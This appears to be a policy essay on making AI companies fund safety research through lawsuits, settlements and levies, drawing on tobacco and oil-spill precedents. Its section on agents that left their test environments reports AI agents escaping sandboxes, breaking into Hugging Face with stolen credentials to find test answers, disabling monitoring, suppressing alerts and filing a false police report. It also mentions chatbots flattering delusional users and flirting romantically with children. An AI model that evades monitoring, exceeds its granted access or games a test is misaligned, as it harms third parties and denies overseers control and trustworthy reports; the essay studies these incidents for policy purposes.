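AI does not yet meet the harm condition by the standard that tobacco met in 1964. No official scientific body is known to have attributed deaths or widespread injury to chatbots. But Meta settled while the science was still in dispute, after individual tragedies and embarrassing documents had become public. Chatbot companies are approaching that lower standard. *Attorney General Skrmetti Leads 44 States in Demanding Companies End Predatory AI* (Tennessee Attorney General's Office, 2025) quotes internal Meta rules that let its AI assistants "flirt and engage in romantic roleplay with children". The 44 attorneys general did not need to establish an effect on children's health before they wrote to 13 companies about such conduct.

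AI is closer to meeting the liability condition. According to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026), Florida is seeking up to $10,000 per violation and says ChatGPT has millions of users in the state. If a court found one violation for each of two million users, the penalty could reach $20 billion, more than OpenAI's 2025 revenue of about $13 billion. Courts rarely impose the maximum, and Florida still has to win. But even a small chance of such penalties in ten states is enough to affect what a company will pay to settle.

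Settlement money also tends to fund research on the injury in the lawsuit. The flight attendants' settlement paid for research on diseases caused by smoking, and Meta's foundation is to study teenagers' well-being. A settlement over suicides linked to chatbots would therefore most likely support research on chatbots and mental health. That research would be valuable, and some of it would overlap with AI safety, because a chatbot that prolongs a conversation by flattering a delusional user is also failing to behave as its makers intended. But it would do little to help researchers learn how to contain an AI agent or stop it from helping a terrorist.

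A legislature angry about children's deaths could tax AI companies and reserve the money for safety research in general, and the companies would struggle to explain why the research should be narrower. A defender of the pessimistic argument could object that AI has to meet both conditions again for catastrophic risks in particular, but politicians may not make that distinction.

### Agents that left their test environments

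On 21 July 2026 OpenAI announced that its agents had escaped an isolated test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that the agents used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), California alleges that about 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days. The agents accessed five customer datasets, and Hugging Face concluded that they had been looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test.

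OpenAI had deliberately removed some of the models' usual safeguards for testing, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. OpenAI said it learned that it had lost control only days later, when Hugging Face told it. In another incident, OpenAI's agents gained administrator access to critical systems inside the company.

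Other developers have had similar failures. In September Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had given the models access to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic found that the models had discounted evidence that their environment was real. Google and Meta also confirmed that their models had entered other companies' systems during tests.

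In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), four non-profits allege that AI agents gained unauthorised access to an Australian government health database, tried to hack a university's digital library in New Mexico, and made a false report to the Philadelphia police. They are suing Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX for an injunction, which would not raise money for research.

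OpenAI's public account of its incidents may hurt it in court. California says the company publicly disclosed only 27 incidents, then admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Stan (2026) reports in *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack* that 15 attorneys general had already told OpenAI to preserve its records, including notes that an agent left itself about escaping its controls. California complains that OpenAI has so far answered its subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted messages. OpenAI says it has been transparent, published detailed technical reports and strengthened its safeguards. It also objects to being singled out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has found.

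The other companies' disclosures support that last point, but it is a weak legal defence because a court can find a whole industry careless. It is a better argument for a levy on every large developer than for a settlement with one.

### Harm, near miss or neither

The Hugging Face intrusion did some harm. The agents got into private data, and Hugging Face had to investigate and repair the breach. But the damage was small compared with an ordinary criminal attack on a large company, and nobody is known to have been hurt.

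It is more important as a near miss, because it could have caused serious harm if a few circumstances had been different. How close it came depends on the kind of catastrophe, but it came fairly close to a large cyberattack. The agents had the skill to break into a well-defended company and worked for days before their developer noticed, so a different goal or target could have made the outcome much worse. An agent with the same abilities inside a hospital network could endanger patients by interfering with the wrong system.

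The incident is weaker evidence that people came close to permanently losing control of AI. The agents were trying to pass a test, and there is no sign that they tried to make themselves impossible to shut down. A sceptic can reasonably call the episode a software security failure with an unusual cause. But Boone notes OpenAI's report in October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. Developers rely on that monitoring to notice when an agent is out of control.

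The incidents are neither harm nor a near miss from biological misuse. They don't show whether a model would help someone make a pathogen, or whether that person could succeed. Supporters of a levy have to justify research on this risk with laboratory tests and expert judgement, which legislatures will ignore according to the pessimistic argument.

California has a legal reason to play down how strange the July attack was, because OpenAI would have a better defence against a claim of carelessness if nobody could have predicted it. The state dismisses talk of "rogue" AI as science fiction and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", although it also says the models do not behave predictably. These claims are compatible, since a company can know that its models tend to break rules without knowing which rule they will break next. A court might decide the case on ordinary questions such as network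 security and staffing, and learn little about why the models behaved as they did.

### What California's suit could pay for

California's case is mainly about loss of control, which brings what plaintiffs sue over closer to what a levy would study. Iowa's October suit had already included a separate count over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents.

The penalties alone might be trivial or very large, depending on how a court counts violations. California is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the total would be $400,000. If it instead counted one violation for every Californian whom OpenAI had misled about its safeguards, the total could be in the billions.

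The public nuisance claim is a better route to research money. A public nuisance is an interference with something the community shares, such as safe roads or clean water, and a court can order the defendant to pay for removing it. California used this claim against companies that had sold lead paint. The courts ordered them to pay to make older homes safe, and the companies settled for $305 million in 2019. The state could similarly ask OpenAI to fund independent work on containing and monitoring AI agents, since nobody yet knows how to do either reliably.

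The attorney general's reasoning supports such a request. *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), from the California Attorney General's Office, argues that the public should not bear the cost of protecting itself from OpenAI's experiments, and safety research is one of those costs. But California has asked for abatement only in general terms, and a judge might order OpenAI only to fix its own test environments. Courts have also been wary of stretching nuisance law, as when Oklahoma lost its judgment against Johnson & Johnson.

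### Damages larger than the company

Lawsuits deter companies only up to the amount they can pay. Suppose an AI system helped cause a pandemic that killed a million Americans. US regulators value preventing one death at roughly $13 million, so the loss would be about $13 trillion, or 15 times the $850 billion valuation of OpenAI in Florida's complaint. The company's value would also collapse as soon as people learned of its role.

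Economists call such a company judgment-proof. If this disaster had a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening, its expected cost to the public would be $1.3 billion. OpenAI's owners could lose at most $850 billion, so their expected loss would be $85 million, even if the damages were a trillion dollars higher. Spending $200 million to eliminate the risk would be well worth it for the public, but the owners would spend more than they expected to save.

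Another weakness of lawsuits is that courts compensate people after an injury, which is little help if the injury is irreversible or the victims are dead. Proving an AI company's liability could also be difficult. If someone used an AI model to make a weapon, that person would be the obvious wrongdoer, and investigators might never establish how much the model had contributed.

Character.AI shows that an AI company can run out of money long before a catastrophe. Investors valued it at $1 billion in 2023, and it filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* shows that lawsuits were not the only cause. In early December the company announced that a buyer had won its platform at auction for more than $32 million, subject to court approval.

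Bankruptcy automatically pauses most private suits. States can usually continue enforcement cases, but they have to compete with other creditors for the money. Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* reports that attorneys general from 41 states and Washington, DC opposed the sale of users' data, including children's private conversations. If the January settlement had promised ten annual payments for research, the researchers would now be creditors too. A plaintiff who wants research money from a young AI company should ask for immediate payment or a guarantee from a richer partner such as Google. A levy on the whole industry is safer because it doesn't depend on any one company surviving.

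### Punitive damages for near misses

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that courts should make companies pay for catastrophic risk before a catastrophe happens. When an AI system causes a smaller injury that could have been a catastrophe, the court would add punitive damages for the risk the company took. Those damages would cover the part of the expected loss that no court could collect after a real disaster. Weil would also hold developers strictly liable for certain AI harms and require them to carry insurance.

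Suppose a company's testing has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a $10 trillion catastrophe, and the company could pay at most $1 trillion. The uncollectible $9 trillion, multiplied by the 1 in 10,000 chance, is an expected loss of $900 million. If the same testing is likely to produce ten near misses that reach court, punitive damages in each case should be $90 million.

Now suppose each near miss causes $2 million of ordinary damage. A better containment system would cost $300 million and halve both the number of near misses and the chance of catastrophe. The public would gain $510 million from the system, $10 million from five fewer near misses and $500 million from the lower risk of catastrophe. The size of the awards determines whether the company would gain enough to buy it.

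| Invented rule | Award in each near-miss case | What the company expects to save with the system | Is it worth $300 million to the company? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary damages only | $2 million | $60 million | No |
| Weil's punitive damages | $92 million | $510 million | Yes |
| Punitive damages limited to nine times ordinary damages | $20 million | $150 million | No |

In each row, $50 million of the saving comes from halving the 1 in 10,000 chance of losing the whole company, and the rest comes from avoiding five near-miss awards. Under Weil's rule, the company's saving equals the public's gain, so the company has the right incentive to buy the system.

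The result depends on the containment system reducing both near misses and catastrophes. A company might find a cheap way to prevent embarrassing near misses without reducing the risk of catastrophe. Weil proposes making punitive damages larger when the precautions that would have prevented the injury would also have reduced the catastrophic risk, and smaller when they would not. This is sensible in theory, but it requires the court to estimate another number.

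Nobody can measure the chance of an AI catastrophe with much confidence. If one expert puts it at 1 in 10,000 and another at 1 in a million, the right award in the example is $90 million by the first estimate and $900,000 by the second. Juries award money for other things that are hard to measure, such as pain, but they rarely face estimates that differ by a factor of 100. Weil can reply that ordinary damages also rest on an estimate, because leaving out the uncollectible risk amounts to estimating it at zero.

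The Constitution is a more definite obstacle. In 2003 the US Supreme Court said that few punitive awards more than nine times the ordinary damages would be lawful, and the table shows how such a limit could defeat the proposal. The limit is not absolute. An Oregon jury ordered Philip Morris to pay a smoker's widow $79.5 million in punitive damages, nearly 100 times her ordinary damages, and the award eventually survived. But in 2007 the Supreme Court held in that case that a jury may not punish a company for injuring people outside the lawsuit. Weil's awards would reflect possible harm to millions of people outside the lawsuit who had not been injured at all. Supporters can cite a 1993 decision in which the court considered the harm that a defendant's scheme could have caused, though the potential victim in that case was the company suing.

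Near misses may also lack a suitable plaintiff. Punitive damages normally require an underlying injury, and the victim of a small intrusion may prefer an apology and repairs to years in court. In many states the plaintiff must also prove malice or recklessness, a requirement Weil would relax. Large awards could also lead companies to hide their failures. OpenAI announced the Hugging Face attack itself, and it might have been less open if each announcement could cost it $90 million. Any version of the proposal would need strict reporting duties, with penalties for concealment larger than the damages for the near miss.

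The money would not automatically go to research either, since a plaintiff normally keeps it. Some states take a share, as Oregon did when it collected 60 percent of the Philip Morris award for a fund that helps crime victims. The same share of a $90 million award would be $54 million, twice what California's tobacco tax gave research in 1990–91, before adjusting for inflation. Reserving that share for AI safety research would require a new law, and a legislature willing to pass one could also impose a levy without waiting for a near miss to reach court.

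## AI fees and levies already enacted or proposed

The largest AI developers must pay New York State's costs of overseeing them from 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final law in March 2026, four months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. When she signed it, no AI company was known to have lost a trial over a death or injury. A legislature can therefore charge AI companies without a disaster or a court defeat, but no legislature is known to have made them pay for safety research.

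### New York's charge for oversight

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* regulates "frontier" models, those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. It charges developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue from all sources, not only AI, in the previous calendar year.

The developers that pay also have the heaviest duties. They must publish how they manage catastrophic risk, defined as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion of property damage. Every three months, they must also send the state a summary of any assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally.

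Under the New York act, a large developer that doesn't file its disclosures or pay its share faces a penalty of $1,000 a day plus the sum it owes, according to the law firm Davis Polk (2026). A company that large could ignore the daily penalty. But the act also forbids it to operate a frontier model in the state without paying, which is a much greater threat if the state can enforce it.

The act sets no amount. It divides the state's costs "in pro rata shares" but does not specify the basis. Suppose the oversight office costs $10 million a year and five companies split the bill equally. Each would pay $2 million, which is 0.4 percent of revenue for a company that takes in $500 million and less than 0.01 percent for one that takes in $30 billion. If the shares were proportional to revenue, every company would pay the same percentage.

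Lawmakers added the charge late. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) explains that neither the earlier versions of the bill nor the California safety law on which New York modelled the final text included it. The legislature had passed a tougher bill in June 2025. Hochul reportedly threatened to veto it or replace all of it with California's law, then negotiated a compromise with its sponsor, Assemblymember Alex Bores.

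The compromise dropped a ban on releasing any model that its developer judged unreasonably dangerous. It also cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, and for later ones from $30 million to $3 million. Developers got these lighter rules in the same negotiation that made them pay for oversight. Drug companies and carmakers made similar exchanges, although MultiState does not report that any AI company offered to pay.

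### What the assessments can pay for

The state may charge developers for the direct and indirect costs of administering the act. The new office must register developers, review reports of safety incidents and, from January 2028, publish a yearly report on the safety of frontier models. It might commission a study for that report and count it as an administrative cost. But the act doesn't require any research or reserve money for it, so the charge is a regulatory fee rather than a research levy.

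Outside scientists will also get less information from the office than its duties suggest. The state's freedom of information law will not apply to the companies' incident reports and risk summaries, and the yearly report can describe incidents only in anonymous, aggregated form. Loss of control over a model counts as a reportable incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. The attack on Hugging Face is not known to have hurt anyone, so a developer could argue that it need not report a similar attack. However, a developer would have to report a model that deceived it to get around the developer's controls, if the deception showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The office can add reporting requirements by regulation.

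New York's AI oversight office hired its first full-time employee, the technology lawyer Marc Gilman, in September 2026 (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026). The office opened registration on 10 November. A week later, the state's attorney general announced a separate unit to enforce the RAISE Act (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026).

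On the day registration opened, New York also announced a centre for independent AI safety research at Binghamton University, to which more than 80 researchers will contribute. The centre's questions include whether people can manipulate AI systems and whether the systems can produce dangerous results (CBS News, *Gov. Hochul establishes New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research*, 2026).

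The money for this centre comes from a $30 million gift from Tom Secunda, a co-founder of the financial data company Bloomberg, and $25 million from the state and its public university system, according to Slashdot's *New York Launches Nation's First State AI Testing Program* (2026), which quotes a Politico article. AI developers are not paying for it. New York had a charge on the industry at the same time but did not use it to fund this safety research programme.

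The state could still connect them in a small way. Hochul's office hopes that the centre's researchers will scrutinise the safety frameworks that developers submit. If the oversight office hired the researchers to do this, it could argue that the cost was part of administering the act. This arrangement would pay for reviews of company documents, but probably not for new work on how to contain an AI agent.

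### A fee without a disaster

The New York State Senate cites concern in its findings that advanced AI systems "could have capabilities that pose catastrophic risks", so lawmakers were acting on a forecast. By March 2026 families had sued over suicides linked to chatbots, but the act addresses a different problem, mass-casualty incidents.

Paying the charge also doesn't protect a developer from lawsuits, because the act leaves people's existing legal rights and remedies intact. According to the pessimistic argument, by contrast, an industry pays only when payment ends or limits its legal exposure.

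Lawmakers set the payment obligation in March 2026, so later incidents and lawsuits can't have caused it, even though ten states had sued OpenAI before the first payments were due in January 2027.

New York's fee therefore disproves the broad argument about all compulsory payments by AI companies, but not the narrower one about research. A fee that covers a regulator's costs is easier to win because the regulator's budget limits it and it saves taxpayers money. Research might cost more, and its findings could lead to new restrictions. The federal fees on tobacco companies also show that winning a fee doesn't mean a research earmark will follow.

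New York nevertheless now has a legal definition of a large developer, a register and a way to send bills, which removes one practical obstacle to charging an unlicensed industry. To add a research charge, the legislature would only have to amend the section on assessments. The office may recommend changes to the act in its yearly reports, so it could propose this amendment in the first one, due in 2028.

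### Who would pay under other proposals

Other proposals would raise much more than New York's fee, but mostly for other purposes. Faivre and Cen describe two from the US Senate. Bernie Sanders's bill would impose a one-time tax on large AI companies, based on their stock, to start a public investment fund. Mark Kelly's AI Horizon Fund would collect contributions from technology companies to support workers, infrastructure and environmental repair.

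Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French AI developer Mistral, has proposed a European levy on AI companies' revenue to support culture. In return, the companies would get legal certainty when they train models on material from the internet.

| Proposal or law | Who pays | Base and rate | Use of the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York's assessments, in force from January 2027 | Frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue | A share of the state's costs | Oversight |
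| Pooled fund (Koivula and Tlaie) | The top AI companies, voluntarily | 0.05 percent of capital spending on general-purpose AI | Independent assessments of models |
| AI taxes (Faivre and Cen) | Depends on the harm | Several options, such as tokens, computing or profits, with no single rate | Oversight, or help for people who bear AI's costs |
| Kelly's AI Horizon Fund | Technology companies | Contributions | Workers, infrastructure, environment |
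| Sanders's bill | Large AI companies | One-time tax based on stock | A public investment fund |
| House bill of September 2026 | AI companies | Revenue or tokens | Jobs, if AI causes mass unemployment |
| Mensch's levy | AI companies that sell in Europe | Revenue | Culture |

None of these reserves money for safety research, though the pooled fund comes closest. Koivula and Tlaie estimate that it would raise roughly $10 million to $50 million from each top company, about what a large American company pays its financial auditors. They want the fund to choose the assessors because an assessor that depends on one client has a reason to overlook problems, as Arthur Andersen did when it audited Enron. But the fund would reserve no money for research on how to remove the dangerous abilities that assessors find, or for the research that the tests themselves need.

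Faivre and Cen include public research infrastructure among the things AI oversight needs. They suggest that tax revenue could pay for a database of mental health incidents linked to chatbots, but warn that the money may go elsewhere unless the law earmarks it.

Their distinction between two kinds of tax is useful for safety research. A tax meant to discourage a harmful activity should roughly equal the damage it does, and nobody can calculate that figure for catastrophic AI risk. Gabriel Weil's proposal for punitive damages has the same difficulty. A tax meant to raise money can be set from a budget alone. Legislators whose estimates of the chance of a catastrophe differ by a factor of 100 could still agree that $100 million a year of research is worth having.

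The proposals favour groups that can cause trouble for politicians or companies. Displaced workers can vote, and people who live near data centres can oppose their construction. Virginia lawmakers have approved what Faivre and Cen believe is the first American tax tied directly to data centres' electricity use. Writers and musicians can sue over the use of their work, so companies might find Mensch's levy worth paying. AI safety researchers have no comparable leverage, but they could seek a share of a fund for workers, much as researchers in California's tobacco campaign got 5 percent of the tax by joining a coalition with hospitals.

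AI executives are more willing than cigarette makers were to discuss taxes on their own industry. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has emphasised taxation as a way to redistribute income if AI displaces workers, and Sam Altman has proposed an American Equity Fund to spread the gains from owning AI companies. These proposals could cost the companies far more than a research levy. Unlike payments to displaced workers, though, a research levy could fund studies whose findings delay the release of a model.

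### Do voluntary grants prevent a levy?

AI companies have given modest sums to outside safety researchers. In October 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the AI Safety Fund, with more than $10 million from the companies and several philanthropists. OpenAI offered another $10 million in grants that December. In February 2026 it promised $7.5 million to the Alignment Project, a research fund run by Britain's AI Security Institute. The OpenAI Foundation has pledged $25 billion, but that also covers medical research.

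Grants like these could be a cheap way for AI companies to avoid being forced to fund research. Tobacco planners promoted voluntary agreements for that reason, and American electricity companies founded their own research institute when the Senate was considering a tax. An AI company can point to its grants when a legislator proposes a levy, and researchers who depend on those grants may hesitate to support the levy.

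In New York, by contrast, voluntary action became an argument for a law. In the RAISE Act's findings, lawmakers acknowledged that major developers had already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but they made the practice compulsory because some companies disclosed too little. British ministers made a similar case against voluntary payments by gambling companies. Voluntary arrangements may delay a law for years and still make it easier to write, since they show what companies can afford and which ones contribute little.

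No legislature is known to have voted on an AI research levy, so there is no good test yet of whether grants have held one back. The companies' own warnings might make it harder for them to oppose such a levy. Spangler notes that executives of several major AI companies called for an industry-wide slowdown in September 2026. It would be awkward for them to argue soon afterwards that independent safety research was unnecessary.

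### What a levy could raise

Britain's gambling levy charges online operators 1.1 percent, and a fifth of the proceeds goes to research. If AI companies took in $100 billion a year, a levy on the same terms would raise $1.1 billion, including $220 million for research.

By the spring of 2026 OpenAI was taking in about $2 billion a month, and Anthropic had reached an annual rate of more than $30 billion. Together that is at least $54 billion a year.

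| Revenue the levy covers | Amount | Whole levy at 1.1 percent | Research share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 | $13 billion | $143 million | $29 million |
| OpenAI and Anthropic, annual rate in spring 2026 | $54 billion | $594 million | $119 million |
| Round figure | $100 billion | $1.1 billion | $220 million |
| Meta, all revenue in 2025 | $200 billion | $2.2 billion | $440 million |

Even the spring 2026 figure would be large for this field. Faivre and Cen report that Congress gave the National Institute of Standards and Technology at least $55 million for AI research in fiscal year 2026, including up to $10 million for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal office that tests advanced models. A levy on two companies would have raised more than twice that $55 million. OpenAI's research share would have been about $53 million a year, seven times its gift to the Alignment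 Project.

The last row shows why a levy's base matters at least as much as its rate. Meta earns nearly all its money from advertising. A levy on all its revenue would raise more for research than one on OpenAI and Anthropic combined, but Meta could fairly object that it was being charged for products that had little to do with frontier models. A levy on AI revenue alone would avoid this, but Meta could then give its models away or build them into Instagram and report almost no AI revenue. Legislators could instead charge such companies by the computing power they use.

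The British comparison also overstates the result. Gambling operators pay only on what they keep after paying out winnings. AI companies also have a large unavoidable cost, the computing power that answers customers' requests. If they spent half their revenue on it and the law let them deduct it, the research share on $100 billion of revenue would fall to $110 million.

AI revenue can also grow much faster than the number of qualified researchers. If levy revenue doubled every year, it could fund weak projects, so a law might cap the annual research budget and save the rest of the money for later years.

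### Routes after the 2026 elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January 2027. A tax bill would still need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both houses to override a veto. Trump has called worst-case AI scenarios a "hoax", according to Spangler, and he would be unlikely to sign a levy for research on those scenarios unless he got something in return.

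Budget reconciliation would remove only the filibuster as an obstacle. It suits a levy because a levy raises money, and Congress can send the proceeds to a research fund in the same bill. It is less suitable for rules that would make the research independent, because senators can object to any provision whose effect on the budget is merely incidental, and keeping the provision then takes 60 votes. A requirement to give researchers access to AI models would probably be open to that objection, and some conflict-of-interest rules might be too. Congress could therefore create a research fund without guaranteeing that the scientists it supports could study the most advanced models.

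Congress has imposed a research levy before. In 2010 it created an institute to compare medical treatments, and health insurers and employers that insure their own workers now help fund it with a yearly fee of more than $3 for each person they cover. The fee is a useful model for collecting money but a weaker political precedent, because insurers can benefit from learning which treatments work, and the research was not about harm that insurers cause.

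State ballot measures avoid both the filibuster and a presidential veto. On 3 November voters sided against data centres in nearly all of 41 local measures, by CNBC's count. Their main complaints were about electricity bills, water and pollution, so the results show hostility to the industry more than demand for safety research. California is the obvious place for a statewide attempt, since many leading developers are based there. Its legislature needs a two-thirds vote to raise a tax, but a citizens' initiative needs only a majority of voters. Campaigners would have to wait until November 2028, because California initiatives appear only on general election ballots in even-numbered years.

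Such a campaign would need rich allies, as California's tobacco campaign did. AI companies could easily spend more than the cigarette makers' $21.4 million to oppose it. Starting in state legislatures would cost less, and New York has already passed the harder part of the law.

### Preemption as the price

A federal bill could offer AI companies preemption of state laws in return for a research levy and national safety duties. Such a bill would normally need 60 votes in the Senate because it would do much more than raise money. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI laws from a reconciliation bill, even though the ban's supporters had tied it to federal funding so that it would qualify for reconciliation.

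Companies want such a bargain. In October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web, the bill would override some state laws, and safety advocates thought it weaker than the main bill before Congress. Anthropic said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. Levy advocates could ask for the revised bill to include a research fund.

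How much the companies would pay depends on which state laws disappear. New York's and California's safety laws are fairly similar. They use the same size thresholds and much of the same text, though New York requires reports of serious incidents within 72 hours and California within 15 days. New York's office may also accept compliance with an equally strict federal reporting rule, but Davis Polk notes that no such rule exists yet. Replacing these two laws with a national standard would save a large developer some paperwork, but probably not hundreds of millions of dollars.

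Protection from lawsuits would be worth much more to a company than a research levy would cost it. Suppose a company with $30 billion in revenue faces a 1 percent chance each year of a $20 billion penalty under state consumer protection laws. Its expected loss is $200 million a year. If a deal removed that risk and charged the company only the research share of a British-style levy, $66 million a year, the company would gain $134 million a year. Legislators who accepted the deal would be selling the protection for a third of its value to the company and giving up the pressure that makes the company careful.

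Preemption of safety rules is therefore a better concession to trade than immunity from suits, even though it raises less money. If Congress does limit liability, the same act should include the research share, or researchers could get nothing, as they did with vaccines.

The states may also lose this leverage without getting anything for it. Trump's executive order of December 2025 set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. If it wins, companies will no longer have to follow some of those laws. A White House official told Newsday that the most restrictive states "should not dictate national AI policy".

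### Competitiveness and who bears the cost

Faivre and Cen list the main economic objections to AI taxes, including that they may slow innovation or drive companies to places with lower taxes. The risk that companies will move depends on what the government taxes. A company can avoid a charge on a data centre's electricity by moving the data centre abroad, but it would still owe a charge on sales to American customers unless it stopped selling to them. Many countries already make foreign companies collect tax on digital services they sell to local customers, and Mensch wants his levy to apply to foreign developers that sell in Europe.

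A sales-based levy would still miss some competitors. Anyone can download certain Chinese models and run them without paying the developer, so there is no sale to tax. Rules for small rivals were important in the tobacco settlement for the same reason. But a 1.1 percent charge would rarely decide which model a customer chooses, because AI model prices vary widely. It would matter more to a company with thin margins that competes mainly on price.

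The $500 million threshold could distort competition among smaller American developers. If a 1.1 percent levy applied to all revenue once a company passed the threshold, growing from $499 million to $501 million would cost the company about $5.5 million in tax, so it would do better to postpone a few sales until January. Taxing only the revenue above $500 million would reduce the bill to $11,000 and remove the incentive to delay sales.

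Customers would probably pay much of the levy, as smokers did. If a company passed on the whole 1.1 percent, a $20 monthly subscription would rise by 22 cents, of which about 4 cents would go to research. Many customers are businesses, which would pass some of the cost on to their own customers. Congress could put more of the burden on the companies' owners by taxing profits instead, but a developer that spends heavily on new models can have large sales and no profit to tax. Research projects last for years and need a predictable income, so revenue is the better base even if customers pay most of the levy.

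## Whether to wait for a disaster or prepare the law beforehand

California and Britain have imposed research levies without lawsuits, though such levies are rare. AI safety advocates therefore have to decide whether to spend the next few years building up AI companies' liability and ask for research money when the companies want to settle, or to seek a levy now, before the harm that the research might prevent.

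The case for pursuing liability first is that companies facing large penalties will accept terms they would otherwise spend heavily to defeat. A lawsuit may also make internal documents public even if it fails, whereas a failed levy campaign uses up money and goodwill.

The case for acting now is that research takes years and some harms are permanent. Suppose, with invented figures, that a certain kind of AI disaster has a 2 percent chance of happening each year, and that a research programme would halve that chance after five years. If the programme starts now, the chance of at least one disaster in 20 years is about 22 percent. If it starts only after the first disaster, the chance is about 33 percent. Late research could still prevent a second disaster, but only if people can recover from the first. The argument is weak in assuming that research would halve the risk, since nobody knows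 how much it would help.

Acting early also gives companies less time to mislead governments. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) says that oil and tobacco companies misled governments, but it does not suggest that AI companies have the same motives.

An attorney general can sue while a legislator drafts a bill, so the two strategies conflict mainly when companies demand immunity from lawsuits in exchange for paying a levy.

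### Why disasters favour finished bills

In political science, a "focusing event" is a sudden, rare and harmful event that moves a neglected problem up the political agenda. The encyclopedia article *Agenda Setting and the Policy Process* notes that such events can reveal possible future harms as well as present ones, so a near miss may qualify. Smoking never produced a focusing event, because its deaths mounted slowly in official statistics. The textbook chapter *Policy Streams and “Windows” of Opportunity* points out that governments often ignore changes of that kind.

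In 1984 the political scientist John Kingdon described how a "policy window" for a new law opens when people recognise a problem, somebody has a workable solution and the political mood is favourable, all at the same time. These windows usually close quickly. Drafting a bill and finding sponsors can take years, so a disaster mostly helps people who have already done that work. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that American drug makers did not have to get new medicines approved until after a toxic medicine, elixir sulfanilamide, killed more than 100 people in 1937. By then a bill to strengthen the drug laws had been before Congress for four years.

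A policy window can open without a disaster. The same paper notes that industry leaders championed the Air Commerce Act of 1926 because they thought aircraft could not succeed commercially without federal safety rules. When a window opens, a bill that is ready has the advantage, whether or not it is the best one. After an AI disaster, the companies would have their own drafts to offer.

### The oil spill bills, 1975 to 1990

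The US Oil Pollution Act of 1990 shows both the value of preparation and its limits. *Oil Spill Compensation and Liability Legislation* (Jones, 1989) wearily recounts the 14 years before it. Walter Jones chaired the House committee that kept approving bills for an industry-financed fund to clean up spills and compensate victims. The House passed a version in five Congresses and the Senate passed its own twice, but the two never agreed. The main obstacle was whether federal law should displace the states' liability laws and cleanup funds.

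Other spills had not broken the deadlock. The tanker *Argo Merchant* leaked an estimated 8.5 million gallons off Nantucket in the winter of 1976–77, and the House passed a bill by 322 votes to 59 in September 1977, but the bill failed. In 1980 public alarm over toxic waste overtook concern about oil spills, and Congress created a fund for hazardous waste instead, dropping the oil provisions in the final negotiations. A disaster in a related field can therefore end the chance to pass a law.

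In 1986 Congress dropped the rest of the oil bill but kept the tax, which would start only if Congress passed the dropped provisions by September 1987. After missing that deadline, Congress extended it to the end of 1990. According to the U.S. Coast Guard's *The Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund (OSLTF)*, the fund existed for years without authority to collect or spend money.

On 24 March 1989 the *Exxon Valdez* spilled about 11 million gallons of oil in Alaska. House and Senate negotiators agreed on a final bill on 26 July 1990, according to *1990 Oil Spill Bill* (1990). The bill became law three weeks later. Most of the later dates come from the Congressional Research Service's *The Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund Tax* (2019).

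| Date | Event | Tax or fee on each barrel |
|---|---|---|
| 1976 | House committee approves a $200 million fund, but the bill dies | Up to 3 cents proposed |
| 1986 | Congress creates the fund with a conditional tax | 1.3 cents, not collected |
| March 1989 | *Exxon Valdez* spill | None |
| January 1990 | Tax begins | 5 cents |
| August 1990 | Oil Pollution Act authorises use of the fund, including for research | 5 cents |
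| 1995 to 2006 | Congress lets the tax lapse, then restores it | None until 2006 |
| 2006 to 2018 | Congress raises the tax twice, then lets it lapse again | 5 cents, later 8, then 9 |

In *After Disaster*, Birkland credits public outrage over the damage in Alaska with ending the 14-year deadlock. Congress could act within 17 months of the spill because the drafts already existed, but they had achieved little before then.

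Waiting also improved the terms. The tax began at nearly four times the 1986 rate, and the final act left states free to keep their own liability laws and funds, which the oil industry had wanted to displace. A defender of the liability-first strategy could fairly cite both improvements, but they came after a spill that cost more than $2 billion to clean up.

Birkland contrasts the spill with the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The meltdown's effects were hard to see, the politics of nuclear power were already polarised, and the results were less concrete. The AI break-ins of 2026 look more like Three Mile Island in that they produced no images like those of oil-covered birds after the spill.

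### Research money after the spill

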